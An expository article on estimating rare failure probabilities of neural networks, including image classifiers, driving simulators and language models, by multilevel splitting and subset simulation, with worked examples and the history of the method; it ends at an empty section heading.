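# Estimating neural network failure probabilities with multilevel splitting and subset simulation

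## What is being estimated and why ordinary sampling fails

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by random simulation. It writes this small probability as a product of larger ones and estimates each with a population of samples that moves step by step towards the event. Structural engineers use a closely related version, subset simulation, to estimate how often a tall building or a bridge would fail in an earthquake. Since the late 2010s researchers have also applied splitting to neural networks, where the rare event is a failure, such as an image classifier mislabelling a slightly altered picture, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian in simulation, or a language model producing a harmful output.

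Estimating how often a system fails differs from finding a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which reviews simulation-based testing for cars, aircraft and robots, separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. A tester who finds one failing input learns only that the probability of failure is above zero. It could be 10⁻⁷, which means about a hundred failures over a billion uses, or 10⁻¹¹, which means there will probably be none.

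### Network, input distribution and score

A failure probability has a definite value only once someone has fixed a network, an input distribution, and a score function with a failure threshold. The input distribution is a stated probability distribution over the inputs that the network will meet. The score function s gives each input x a number that rises as x gets closer to failure, and x fails when s(x) reaches the threshold τ. The failure probability is

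p = P(s(X) ≥ τ),

where X is a random input from the input distribution.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), which brought splitting to neural network testing, sets up the problem this way with a threshold of zero. In one of its examples, the network classifies handwritten digits, and the input distribution is uniform over all images within a distance ε of an original image. The classifier computes one raw output, or logit, per class and picks the class with the largest. The score is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the class chosen for the original image. When the score reaches zero, another class's logit equals that of the original class, and the label can change.

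The same scheme applies to quite different systems. For a simulated car or aircraft, an input is a sequence of random disturbances over time, and engineers build its distribution from data or expert judgement. Corso and colleagues report that the usual measure of danger is the miss distance, the closest approach between two vehicles. Reversing its sign gives a score that rises towards a collision. For a language model, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, draw random prompts from a specified distribution and ask how often the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranks highest to come next is one particular target. The score can be the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

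Changing the input distribution changes p for the same network. As Webb and colleagues shrank ε, the failure probability of their digit classifier fell along a smooth curve. The distribution can also include attackers. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a rare-event method for classifiers and language models, poses the problem of finding the probability of a safety violation per turn of conversation when a fraction η of a service's users are adversarial. This works if we know how common the attackers are and what they type. Webb and colleagues concede that, against an adversary who searches for the worst input, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than the share of inputs that fail, since the failing inputs may have almost no probability, or none, under the chosen distribution.

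### The error of plain sampling

The ordinary way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo: draw N independent inputs from the input distribution, run the network on each, and report the fraction that fail. The error of this estimate follows from a short calculation, which Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out in full. Let Iᵢ equal 1 if the i-th input fails and 0 if it does not. The mean of Iᵢ is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, Iᵢ² is the same as Iᵢ, and the variance of Iᵢ is therefore p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent copies leaves the mean at p, so the estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions), and it divides the variance by N. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true probability:

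relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For small p this is very nearly 1/√(Np). Np is the expected number of failures in N runs, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, and 1% requires 10,000. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ with 10% error requires 10ʳ⁺² samples.

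The number of inputs to the network, d, does not appear in the formula, so plain sampling performs equally well with two inputs or a million. Numerical integration on a grid with n points per input needs nᵈ points, which is infeasible for an image. Plain sampling also needs no score function, only whether each run failed. Zuev notes that, for this reason, engineers often keep it as a check on more sophisticated methods. Its one serious weakness is the factor p under the square root.

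### A test case with a known answer

A simple example makes the cost concrete, and because its exact answer is known it can also serve to check any other method. Take d independent inputs x₁, …, x_d, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and a fixed vector w of length 1. The score is the weighted sum

s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

and an input fails when w·x ≥ 5. This is a neural network reduced to a single linear unit. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, with variance w₁² + … + w_d² = 1, so the score follows a standard normal distribution whatever the value of d. The failure probability is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, which is p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ in any dimension. Zuev uses an equivalent example, a plain sum of normal inputs with a threshold, in 2 and in 1,000 dimensions. Since p stays put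 while d grows, any loss of accuracy in high dimension must come from the method.

For a relative error of 10%, plain sampling needs N = (1 − p)/(0.01 p), or about 3.5 × 10⁸ runs. These take a few seconds for the linear example. At one second per run, which is quick for a driving simulation or a long reply from a language model, they would take eleven years on one machine. Webb and colleagues spent about an hour on each plain estimate of 5 × 10⁶ samples for an image classifier with about two million parameters. At that rate, 3.5 × 10⁸ runs would take nearly three days for perturbations of a single image.

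With only a million runs of the test case, the expected number of failures is 0.29, so there is a 75% chance of seeing none and estimating the probability as exactly zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10⁻⁶, about three and a half times the true value, because a million runs cannot produce an estimate between zero and 10⁻⁶. The same pattern appears in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026), where the true probability was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and most of the 30 independent repetitions at each small budget returned zero.

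Seeing no failures in N runs still puts an upper bound on p. The chance of this result is about e^(−Np), which drops to 5% when Np = 3, so p is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Three million clean runs put p below one in a million, but that result is likely whether p is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹².

The probability p below which plain sampling becomes impractical depends on how much compute each run takes. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a level that is hard to estimate by plain sampling. Parulekar and Liu treat the range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as impractical to estimate this way for language models.

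Besides splitting, there are two main ways to reduce the number of samples needed. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the network fails more often, and weights each failure by the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states, for tests of language models, that the weighted average is unbiased so long as the new distribution can produce every input that might cause a failure.

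Formal verification analyses the network mathematically and either proves that no input in a stated set causes a failure or finds one that does. It gives a yes-or-no answer rather than the failure frequency that sampling estimates, and it is hard to scale to large networks because it must account for every input in the set.

On small networks, formal verification can reveal failures that plain sampling misses. Webb and colleagues tested a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal methods could settle. Of these, 172 could be violated by some input and the other 328 could not. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ samples per property found no violation for 8 of the 172, while splitting found violations for all of them. If the probability of violating any one of those 8 properties had been above 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, plain sampling would have had at most a 5% chance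 of finding no violation, so the probabilities were presumably lower.

### A small probability as a product

Splitting rests on an identity from elementary probability. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ, which are intermediate thresholds on the score ending at the failure threshold. An input that reaches one level has necessarily reached all the lower ones, so

P(s(X) ≥ τ) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ L_K | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1}).

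The bar means "given that". Each conditional probability is the ratio P(s(X) ≥ L_k)/P(s(X) ≥ L_{k−1}), and multiplying the ratios cancels everything except the last numerator. Zuev illustrates this with the probability of getting m heads in m coin flips. Each flip has probability ½ of coming up heads given that all earlier flips did, and multiplying these m factors gives 1/2ᵐ. The identity is exact for any choice of levels, so error comes only from estimating the factors.

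In the test case, take levels at 2.5, 4 and 5. The normal distribution gives P(s ≥ 2.5) = 0.00621. Among inputs that score at least 2.5, a fraction 0.00510 score at least 4, and among those a fraction 0.00905 reach 5. The product is

0.00621 × 0.00510 × 0.00905 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

If independent samples were available at every stage, the squared relative errors of the factors would approximately add, so an overall error of 10% would allow each of the three factors an error of 10%/√3, or 5.8%. The formula for plain sampling then gives about 48,000 samples for the first factor, 59,000 for the second and 33,000 for the third. The total is roughly 140,000, compared with 350 million for direct sampling.

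Those samples are hard to obtain. Estimating the third factor takes 33,000 inputs that score at least 4, and only about one random input in 31,600 does. Drawing inputs at random and keeping only those would take around a billion runs for this factor alone, three times as many as plain sampling would need for the whole estimate. Splitting therefore saves runs only if it can use existing high-scoring inputs to generate new ones in few runs, which a Markov chain makes possible.

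### Markov chains and the Metropolis-Hastings rule

A Markov chain is a sequence of random points in which each new point depends only on the one before it. We can choose the rule for generating the next point so that, over many steps, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under any desired distribution. Here the desired distribution is the input distribution restricted to inputs that score at least the current level L.

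The Metropolis-Hastings rule is the standard recipe for such moves. Write f(x) for the density of the input distribution, which measures how likely inputs near x are. From the current point x, with s(x) ≥ L, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a candidate x′ from a proposal distribution g(x′ | x), for example by adding a small normal random number to each coordinate of x.
2. Run the network on x′. If s(x′) is below L, reject the candidate.
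3. Otherwise compute r = f(x′)g(x | x′) / (f(x)g(x′ | x)) and accept the candidate with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more.
4. After an acceptance the chain moves to x′. After a rejection it stays at x, and x counts again as the next point.

When the proposal is symmetric, as likely to go from x to x′ as back, the two g terms cancel and r is simply f(x′)/f(x). In the single-input test case, with a level of 4 and a current point at 4.2, a candidate at 3.9 fails the level check, so the chain stays put. A candidate at 4.05 is closer to the centre of the bell curve, where the density is higher, so the chain always accepts it. A candidate at 4.5 has only 0.27 times the density at 4.2, so the chain accepts it about one time in four. Together, the level check and the density ratio make the chain's samples follow the tail of the bell curve above 4 in the long run.

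In the symmetric case, g(x′ | x) = g(x | x′). Under the restricted distribution, the rate of moves from x to x′ is proportional to f(x) × g(x′ | x) × min(1, f(x′)/f(x)), which equals g(x′ | x) × min(f(x), f(x′)). Swapping x and x′ does not change this expression, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays the same.

The samples that survive a level already follow the input distribution restricted to that level, as Zuev points out, so a Markov chain started from them only has to preserve that distribution. Splitting copies the survivors to refill the population of particles, then uses Metropolis-Hastings moves to spread the copies out. If the moves are too few or too small, the copies stay near their parents, and ten thousand particles may hold little more information than the few survivors they were copied from.

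Each move requires a run of the network to compute the candidate's score for the level check. In the collision experiment, Webb and colleagues applied 1,000 moves to each of 10,000 particles at every level, or ten million runs per level. The figure of 140,000 above is therefore an ideal, and the actual saving depends heavily on how many moves the particles need.

### What a run returns

A successful splitting run returns a set of inputs on which the network fails and an estimate of p, the product of the estimated factors. Zuev ran subset simulation on his two-dimensional example with a threshold that makes p about 10⁻¹⁰. One run of 9,100 samples gave 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high but of the right order of magnitude. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had less than one chance in a million of finding any failure. In 1,000 dimensions, the average of 100 runs almost matched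 the exact values. Plain sampling with equal budgets did about as well at probabilities around 10⁻³ but began to break down below 10⁻⁵.

The failing inputs approximately follow the input distribution restricted to failures, so they show what a failure would typically look like in use. In the test case, most failures barely cross the threshold (their average score is 5.19), and they look like ordinary inputs in every direction other than w. Anyone can confirm each failure by running the network once, so a non-zero estimate comes with proof that the network can fail, though the probability is still only a statistical estimate.

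If no particle reaches failure, Webb and colleagues stop the run once the running product drops below a preset floor, and report zero with no failing inputs. This is evidence that p lies below the floor, but not proof, because the particles may have moved towards higher scores in a part of the input space with no failures and missed failures elsewhere.

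## Where splitting came from and the two forms it takes

Splitting began in the late 1940s with Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation who was simulating how radiation passes through shields. A good shield stops almost every particle, so nearly all the simulated particle histories end inside it and reveal little about how much radiation gets through. In *Particle histories for plane slabs* (1948), Kahn looked for a compromise between simulating many simple histories and simulating fewer, more complicated ones.

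In 1951 Kahn and Theodore Harris described a rule that *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes as the essence of the method. Whenever a particle enters a more important region, such as a deeper part of the shield, two particles replace it, each with half its weight and its own random path from there. The total weight does not change at a split, so the average weight that gets through the shield is the same as without splitting.

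Suppose a particle has an even chance of crossing each of 20 layers, so that about one in a million gets through. If every particle that crosses one of the first 19 layers is split into two, the population stays roughly constant with depth. A thousand starting particles then produce about 500 that emerge, each with weight 1/2¹⁹, and the estimate is 500/(1,000 × 2¹⁹), or about one in a million. Getting 500 particles through without splitting would take about 500 million starting particles. The 500 from splitting give a less precise estimate than 500 independent ones would, because many of them share most of their path.

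### Queues and the number of copies

Researchers next used splitting to study queues. A telecommunications switch holds waiting packets of data in a buffer and loses packets when the buffer is full, and industry standards required the probability of overflow to be extremely small. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, trace the idea of splitting queue simulations to a 1970 paper by A. J. Bayes. They attribute its rediscovery to Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano, who named their 1991 method RESTART, for "repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds".

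The score here is the length of the queue. Each simulation starts with an empty system and stops when the queue overflows or the system empties again. When a simulation reaches a new level, it continues as several copies, each with its own random subsequent arrivals and service times. In RESTART, a simulation splits every time it crosses a level, even one it has crossed before. Glasserman and colleagues analysed the simpler version, which splits a simulation only the first time it reaches each level.

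They modelled the copies as a family tree. If each simulation that reaches a level continues as R copies, and each copy reaches the next level with probability ρ, then on average Rρ of them succeed. After K levels, one starting simulation has (Rρ)ᴷ successful descendants on average. The population dies out when Rρ is below 1, and when Rρ is above 1 the population and the computing time grow exponentially. The best choice is therefore R = 1/ρ, which keeps the population steady. Kahn and Harris's doubling fits this rule when ρ is ½.

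Glasserman and colleagues tested the rule on a small queueing network whose overflow probability they could compute exactly. The probability that the queue reached 40 jobs before the system emptied was 5.68 × 10⁻¹³. Placing a level at every second job gave 20 levels and a ρ of about 0.24, for which the rule gives 4.1 copies. Each run had about 500 seconds of computing time.

| Copies per level | Estimate | Error margin |
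|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 5.44 × 10⁻¹³ | ±16% |
| 4 | 5.49 × 10⁻¹³ | ±5% |
| 5 | 5.40 × 10⁻¹³ | ±10% |
| 6 | 4.92 × 10⁻¹³ | ±33% |
| 7 | 1.52 × 10⁻¹² | ±131% |

With two copies per level, fewer than one descendant per million starts is expected to reach the last level, and none did. With seven, about 45,000 per start are expected to reach it, so the computing time goes to the descendants of a few starts. In a second version of the network, 500 seconds was enough for 490,000 starts with five copies per level, which was close to the best number, but for only 1,150 with eight.

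Since 1/ρ is rarely a whole number, Glasserman and colleagues recommend randomising the number of copies. In one test the best number was 2.33, and rounding it to 2 shrank the population over 40 levels and gave an error margin of 20%. Making three copies a third of the time and two otherwise cut the margin to 6%.

Splitting had appealed to queueing researchers because it seemed to require little analysis of the system, whereas importance sampling requires a good guess at how the rare event comes about. Glasserman and colleagues found that this advantage has limits. They simulated two queues in a row, where jobs leaving the first join the second, and estimated the probability that the second reaches 100 jobs, using its length as the score. The estimate was within 8% of the true value when the second queue was slower, but about 40 times too low when the first was slower. In the latter case,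 the second queue usually reaches 100 jobs after a long build-up in the first drains into it. Levels based only on the second queue's length favour simulations in which the first queue is short, and these rarely go on to reach 100.

### Subset simulation

Structural engineers had a different kind of problem. They wanted to estimate the probability that a building's response to an earthquake would exceed a safe limit at any time during the shaking. They modeled the ground motion as a long series of random numbers, so the input distribution had many dimensions. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, note that analytical solutions are usually unavailable for nontrivial problems.

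In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, Au and Beck (2001) used the same product of conditional probabilities as splitting. They generated the samples for the later factors with Markov chains, using a version of the Metropolis rule that moves one component of the input at a time. They demonstrated the method on a simple oscillator driven by random noise and on a five-storey building in an earthquake, and reported that it is robust to the number of uncertain inputs.

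Subset simulation customarily uses a survival fraction of 0.1. A study of a small electricity grid, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, shows the procedure at work. Its grid has three generating stations, two of them with wind farms, and the five random inputs are three electricity loads and two wind speeds. A short circuit occurs, and the protection system clears it after a fixed time. The grid stays stable if this time is shorter than a critical value, which depends on the random inputs. The score can be the clearing time minus the critical time, with failure at zero. Their procedure, with the score written this way, is:

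1. Draw 1,000 inputs at random, simulate each one, and rank them by score.
2. Set the first level so that the top 100 lie above it.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of these 100 and take nine steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The 100 starting points and 900 new points make the next batch of 1,000.
4. Rank the new batch, set the next level at its top 100, and repeat until this level reaches the failure threshold.
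5. Multiply 0.1 for each level passed by the fraction of the last batch that fails.

A typical run passed three levels, using 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 simulations. On average, about 489 of the final 1,000 samples were failures, which gives an estimated failure probability of 0.1³ × 0.489 = 4.89 × 10⁻⁴. Plain Monte Carlo with 100,000 simulations gave 4.80 × 10⁻⁴.

Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times. The estimates had a relative error of 33%, compared with 69% for plain sampling with 3,700 simulations, and 22 of the 100 plain runs found no failures at all. By the formula for plain sampling, a 33% error would take about 19,000 simulations, five times as many as subset simulation used. The gain is modest because the event is not very rare. For an event ten times rarer, plain sampling would need ten times as many simulations, while subset simulation would need one more batch of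 900 and have a somewhat larger error.

### Copying a simulation midway or moving a finished sample

The queue researchers used copies and the engineers used Markov chains to get many different samples from a few survivors. Which method works depends on when the randomness enters.

*Trajectory splitting* copies a partly finished simulation. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) applies it to wireless networks and states two requirements. The simulator must be able to stop and resume from a saved state, and it must be able to continue with fresh random numbers independent of those already used. López and Azarbahram simulate each particle until it reaches the next level or runs out of time. When a particle reaches the level, they save a checkpoint with everything needed to restart it. They then draw at random from the saved checkpoints until the population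 is back to full size. The copies diverge once they resume because each uses its own random numbers. The method needs no Markov chain, so there is no kernel to choose and no mixing to check.

*Static splitting* deals with a fixed random vector X. In its standard form, given in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Guyader, 2016), a black-box function S assigns X a score S(X). A surviving sample is already a complete input, so its copies are identical until a kernel moves them.

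Trajectory splitting needs randomness that enters while the simulation runs, so it doesn't suit every system that evolves over time. The electricity grid evolves over several seconds, but its loads and wind speeds are set before the simulation starts, so a copy made midway would repeat the original exactly. Either form works for a building in an earthquake. The building is deterministic, but the random shaking arrives over time, so one can keep the shaking up to the moment the building reaches a level and redraw the rest. *Reliability estimation for dynamical systems subject to stochastic excitation using subset simulation* presents this version and shows that its estimates are unbiased. Au, Ching and Beck compared variants of subset simulation in *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*. They describe the Markov chain version as general, while the version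 with trajectory splitting applies to dynamical systems where failure means crossing a limit for the first time.

The linear test case also allows both forms. With d = 100 and equal weights of 0.1, the score is the sum of 100 normal numbers divided by 10. In the trajectory form, the simulation draws the numbers one at a time and adds each, divided by 10, to a running total. If the total reaches 2.5 after 40 numbers, the simulation copies the run. Each copy keeps those 40 numbers, draws 60 new ones, and counts as a failure if its total finishes at 5 or more. In the static form, all 100 numbers are present at once, and the kernel adjusts them slightly while keeping the score above the current level.

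Trajectory splitting cannot change a particle's past. If a failure depends on an unusual early event that the score does not reflect, few of the particles that reach the first level will have had that event, and copying them cannot add it. Glasserman and colleagues met this difficulty with their two queues. A kernel can change any part of the input, including the earliest random numbers, but late in a run most large changes to those numbers push the score below the level, and the chain rejects them.

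### Which form suits which network

An image classifier under random perturbations calls for static splitting because the perturbed image contains all the randomness, and the network computes its answer in one deterministic pass with no intermediate point at which to add more. The same is true when estimating how often a random prompt makes one particular token a language model's most likely next token. The prompt is also a fixed random vector, but it consists of tokens, so the kernel must replace tokens instead of adding small amounts of noise.

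Trajectory splitting suits a language model replying to one fixed prompt. The model samples each token from a distribution that depends only on the text so far, so one can copy a half-written reply and sample a separate ending for each copy. The hard part is designing a score that measures how close an unfinished reply is to a harmful one.

Trajectory splitting can also be used with diffusion image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, if they add fresh noise at each step. In *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation*, Gupta and Juneja (2026) copied partly generated images to reproduce the model's overall output distribution more accurately, which reduced one measure of the error by 17–26% for the same amount of computing. They were not estimating the probability of a rare event, where the gains from splitting can be much larger.

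In simulated driving, the simulator determines which forms of splitting are possible. Corso and colleagues distinguish simulators that turn a whole sequence of disturbances into an outcome from those that can also advance a single time step from a given state. The second kind allows trajectory splitting, provided the saved state includes the memory of the car's software, such as its record of where nearby pedestrians were. Miss distance works well as a score for unfinished drives because the closest approach so far can only shrink over time. With the first kind, the tester has to treat the whole disturbance sequence as one random vector and use a kernel.

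A neural network can also replace the simulator. López and Azarbahram trained a diffusion model to imitate a wireless network and restarted it from checkpoints, and splitting again improved substantially on plain sampling. The result is the learned model's probability, which applies to the real system only if the model has learned the system's rare behaviour correctly.

### Levels found during the run

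All of these methods need levels that are neither too far apart nor too close together. Glasserman and colleagues could tune their splitting to ρ because they had computed the overflow probability exactly, which is impossible for most systems. In a 2000 thesis, M. J. J. Garvels proposed estimating the levels in a trial run that takes about 10% of the computing time, but warned that too small a trial could bias the levels and send the main simulation into the wrong area.

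Cérou and Guyader merged the trial run with the main one. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, estimates the probability that a randomly moving point, which tends to drift down to zero, first climbs to a high barrier M. It starts n simulations at the same point and runs each until it returns to zero, recording the highest value that each one reaches. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Sort the n highest values and keep the simulations with the top k.
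2. Set the new level at the largest value among those it discards.
3. Replace the n − k discarded simulations with new ones that start at this level and run until they return to zero.

The run stops when the next level would be at or above M. If N levels were set before then and a fraction r of the current simulations have reached M, the estimate is r × (k/n)ᴺ. The survival fraction ρ = k/n is fixed in advance, and the method chooses the levels to produce it.

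Cérou and Guyader tested this on a case with a known answer. The point started at 1 with a steady downward drift, and its probability of reaching 12 before 0 was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 20,000 particles, the estimate came within about 5%. Plain sampling would need more than a trillion simulations for a relative error of 5%. They also proved that, as the number of particles n grows, the estimate converges to the true probability and its spread matches that of an estimate made with fixed levels at the ideal spacing. The method also has to sort the particles, which multiplies the work by about log n.

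Their proof covers a point moving continuously along a line. Every simulation then crosses a given level in the same state, so a replacement can start at the level. In a system with many variables, simulations cross a level in different states, so a replacement has to copy a survivor's state.

The same rule applies to static splitting, where the level is set by sorting the scores and a kernel moves the copies, as in the electricity grid study. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) proves that the adaptive estimate is unbiased no matter how many particles each step discards, as long as every replacement is an exact draw from the distribution above the current level. A kernel that takes a limited number of steps from a copied survivor meets this condition only approximately.

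## Running adaptive splitting on a neural network

Webb and colleagues presented their version of adaptive splitting at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2019, and other researchers have since used it as a baseline. It is a form of static splitting and needs nothing from the network except the score of each input it tries.

### The steps

Before a run, the user chooses the number of particles N, the survival fraction ρ, the number of kernel moves M that each particle makes per level, and a floor below which a probability counts as zero. The run then goes as follows:

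1. Draw N inputs independently from the input distribution, run the network on each, and record the scores. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Sort the scores and set the level at the ρN-th highest. If that score is above the failure threshold, use the threshold as the level.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of particles that score at or above the level.
4. If the running estimate is now below the floor, stop and report zero.
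5. If the level equals the failure threshold, stop. Report the running estimate and the particles that fail.
6. Otherwise, draw N new particles at random, with replacement, from those at or above the level.
7. Apply M Metropolis-Hastings moves to each of the N copies, rejecting any candidate that scores below the level. Keep the final positions and their scores, and go back to step 2.

With ρ = 0.1 and no tied scores, step 3 multiplies the estimate by exactly 0.1 in every round except the last. The final estimate is therefore a power of ten times the last round's share, which is between 0.1 and 1.

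Step 7 accounts for almost all the computing time. In the electricity grid study, a level needed only 900 simulations because every step of each chain counted as a sample. Webb and colleagues run a separate chain for each of the N copies and use only its endpoint, so a level takes N × M network runs. But the particles move much further from their parents, and from one another, before the next level uses them. The algorithm moves every particle in each round. Earlier versions moved only the replacements for discarded particles, which lets the unmoved survivors build up correlations over many levels.

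The kernel adds uniform random noise to the input and adjusts the size of this noise, called the step size, for each particle during the run. The target acceptance rate is about 23%, a figure from the theory of random-walk chains. After each batch of M moves, the algorithm halves a particle's step size if its acceptance rate was below the target and multiplies it by 1.02 if the rate was above.

The algorithm adds the logarithms of the shares because the product of the shares can become too small for a computer to store. A graphics processor can score all N particles at once, but the M moves and the levels have to run one after another. Doubling N may therefore take no extra time if the larger batch fits in memory, while doubling M roughly doubles the time.

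### The linear test case by hand

In the linear test case, the score is standard normal and reaches the failure threshold of 5 with probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. This example uses N = 1,000, ρ = 0.1 and M = 20.

The first thousand inputs have scores spread along the bell curve. The 100th highest is close to 1.28, because a standard normal variable exceeds 1.28 with probability 0.1. The algorithm keeps the 100 inputs above this level, draws a thousand copies of them (about ten each) and moves each copy 20 times. If the moves mix well, the scores now follow the part of the bell curve above 1.28. A tenth of that part lies above 2.33, since the probability of exceeding 2.33 is 0.01, and so the second level falls there. The later rounds work in the same way:

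| Round | Level | Share kept | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 5 (failure) | 0.287 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ |

The levels get closer together because the bell curve falls proportionally faster further out. A seventh level set at the top tenth of the particles would be 5.20, which is past the failure threshold of 5, so the algorithm uses 5 instead. About 287 of the thousand particles are above it.

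An actual run would not hit these levels exactly. The running estimate after six rounds is always 10⁻⁶, but the sixth level varies randomly between runs. If it is 4.80, about 36% of the particles above it reach 5, and the final estimate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. If it is 4.70, 22% reach 5, and the final estimate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 0.05 in the sixth level is typical for a thousand particles, and it changes the final estimate by about a quarter.

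The formula for plain sampling gives the same figure. If the particles at each level were independent, each of the first six factors would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, and the last would add 0.0025. The seven terms sum to 0.0565, so the relative error is √0.0565, or about 24%.

The method runs the network 1,000 times for the first scores and 1,000 × 20 times for the moves after each of the six levels, or 121,000 times in all. Webb and colleagues' published algorithm also resamples and moves the particles once more after reaching the threshold. This raises the total to 141,000 runs and gives a full set of 1,000 failing inputs, but doesn't change the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 62 million runs for a 24% error, roughly 500 times as many.

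This saving assumes that 20 moves are enough to make the copies practically independent. If the kernel needed 1,000 moves, the total would rise to about six million runs and the saving would shrink to a factor of ten. The number of levels depends only on the failure probability, so the number of inputs to the network affects the number of runs mainly through M.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, ran Webb and colleagues' code on this linear case, with ρ = 0.1 and M = 20, and compared it with a method whose kernel uses the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. They set the threshold so that the failure probability was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹², used up to 1,024 particles, and repeated each setting 200 times. At 10⁻⁶ the two methods were equally accurate once the number of network runs was large enough. At 10⁻¹² the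 gradient method was clearly more accurate even with the larger numbers of runs, so the choice of kernel matters for very rare failures even with a single linear unit.

### Stopping when the network cannot fail

Webb and colleagues added the floor in step 4 because some networks have no failing input in the set under test. For example, a network may be safe under every small change to an image, and splitting without a floor would then run forever. The engineers who developed splitting rarely had to consider this case, since any building will fail in a strong enough earthquake.

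Suppose the input is a single number x, uniform between 0 and 1. The score is x itself, and failure means reaching a score of 1.2. The levels are about 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, and they never reach 1.2. Each round divides the running estimate by ten, so with a floor of 10⁻²⁰ the run ends after 21 levels and reports zero.

A lower floor lets splitting estimate smaller probabilities but requires more network runs. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves, a floor of 10⁻²⁰ means that each estimate of zero takes about 200 million runs. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Reaching that floor takes 109 levels, so an estimate of zero would take about a billion runs with the same settings. A system that handles a billion inputs a day for a century processes fewer than 10¹⁴ of them, so a failure probability below 10⁻²⁰ would almost never matter if the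 inputs follow the stated distribution. A lower floor is still useful for comparing splitting with formal verification, where a failure counts however improbable it is.

The floor does not help when scores are tied. In the uniform example, 32-bit floating-point numbers have no values between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. After seven or eight levels, nearly all the particles have the same score, so they all count as reaching the level and the surviving share is 1. The running estimate then stops falling before it reaches the floor, and the algorithm loops forever unless the number of rounds is limited, as it is in the 2023 algorithm of Tit and colleagues.

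Webb and colleagues point out that the running estimate can only go down, so once it falls below the floor, continuing the run cannot bring it back above. The true probability may still be above the floor, because the estimate can be too low by chance or if the particles have not moved well.

The random error is small when the population is large. With 10,000 independent particles at each level, it is about a factor of 1.4 after 109 levels, which is negligible next to a floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The error from particles moving poorly, however, is not bounded by the size of the random error.

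Two years before their gradient method, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) replaced the floor with a stopping rule that has a stated error rate. Their paper, *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, tests whether the failure probability is above or below a critical value chosen by the user. The algorithm discards only the lowest-scoring particle in each round and replaces it with a moved copy of another. If every replacement were a perfect draw, the negative logarithm of the probability of exceeding the level after m rounds would be a sum of m independent exponential random variables, each with mean 1/N.

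This makes it possible to calculate how many rounds are enough. For N = 2, a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰ and an error rate of 1%, 64 rounds are enough. If the level is still below the failure threshold after 64 rounds, the test reports that the failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁰. When the true probability is higher than that, the test wrongly reports this at most 1% of the time.

Each round moves only one particle, so with 40 moves per round the test takes about 2,600 network runs. Tit and colleagues put the saving over Webb and colleagues' algorithm at four orders of magnitude. Most of the saving comes from using only two particles, which give a very poor estimate. For a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a typical run would reach the threshold after about 46 rounds, each multiplying the estimate by ½, and return about 10⁻¹⁴. The estimate is correct on average only because a few runs return much larger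 values. The method therefore suits a pass-or-fail decision, but measuring a failure rate still takes a large population.

### Collision detection

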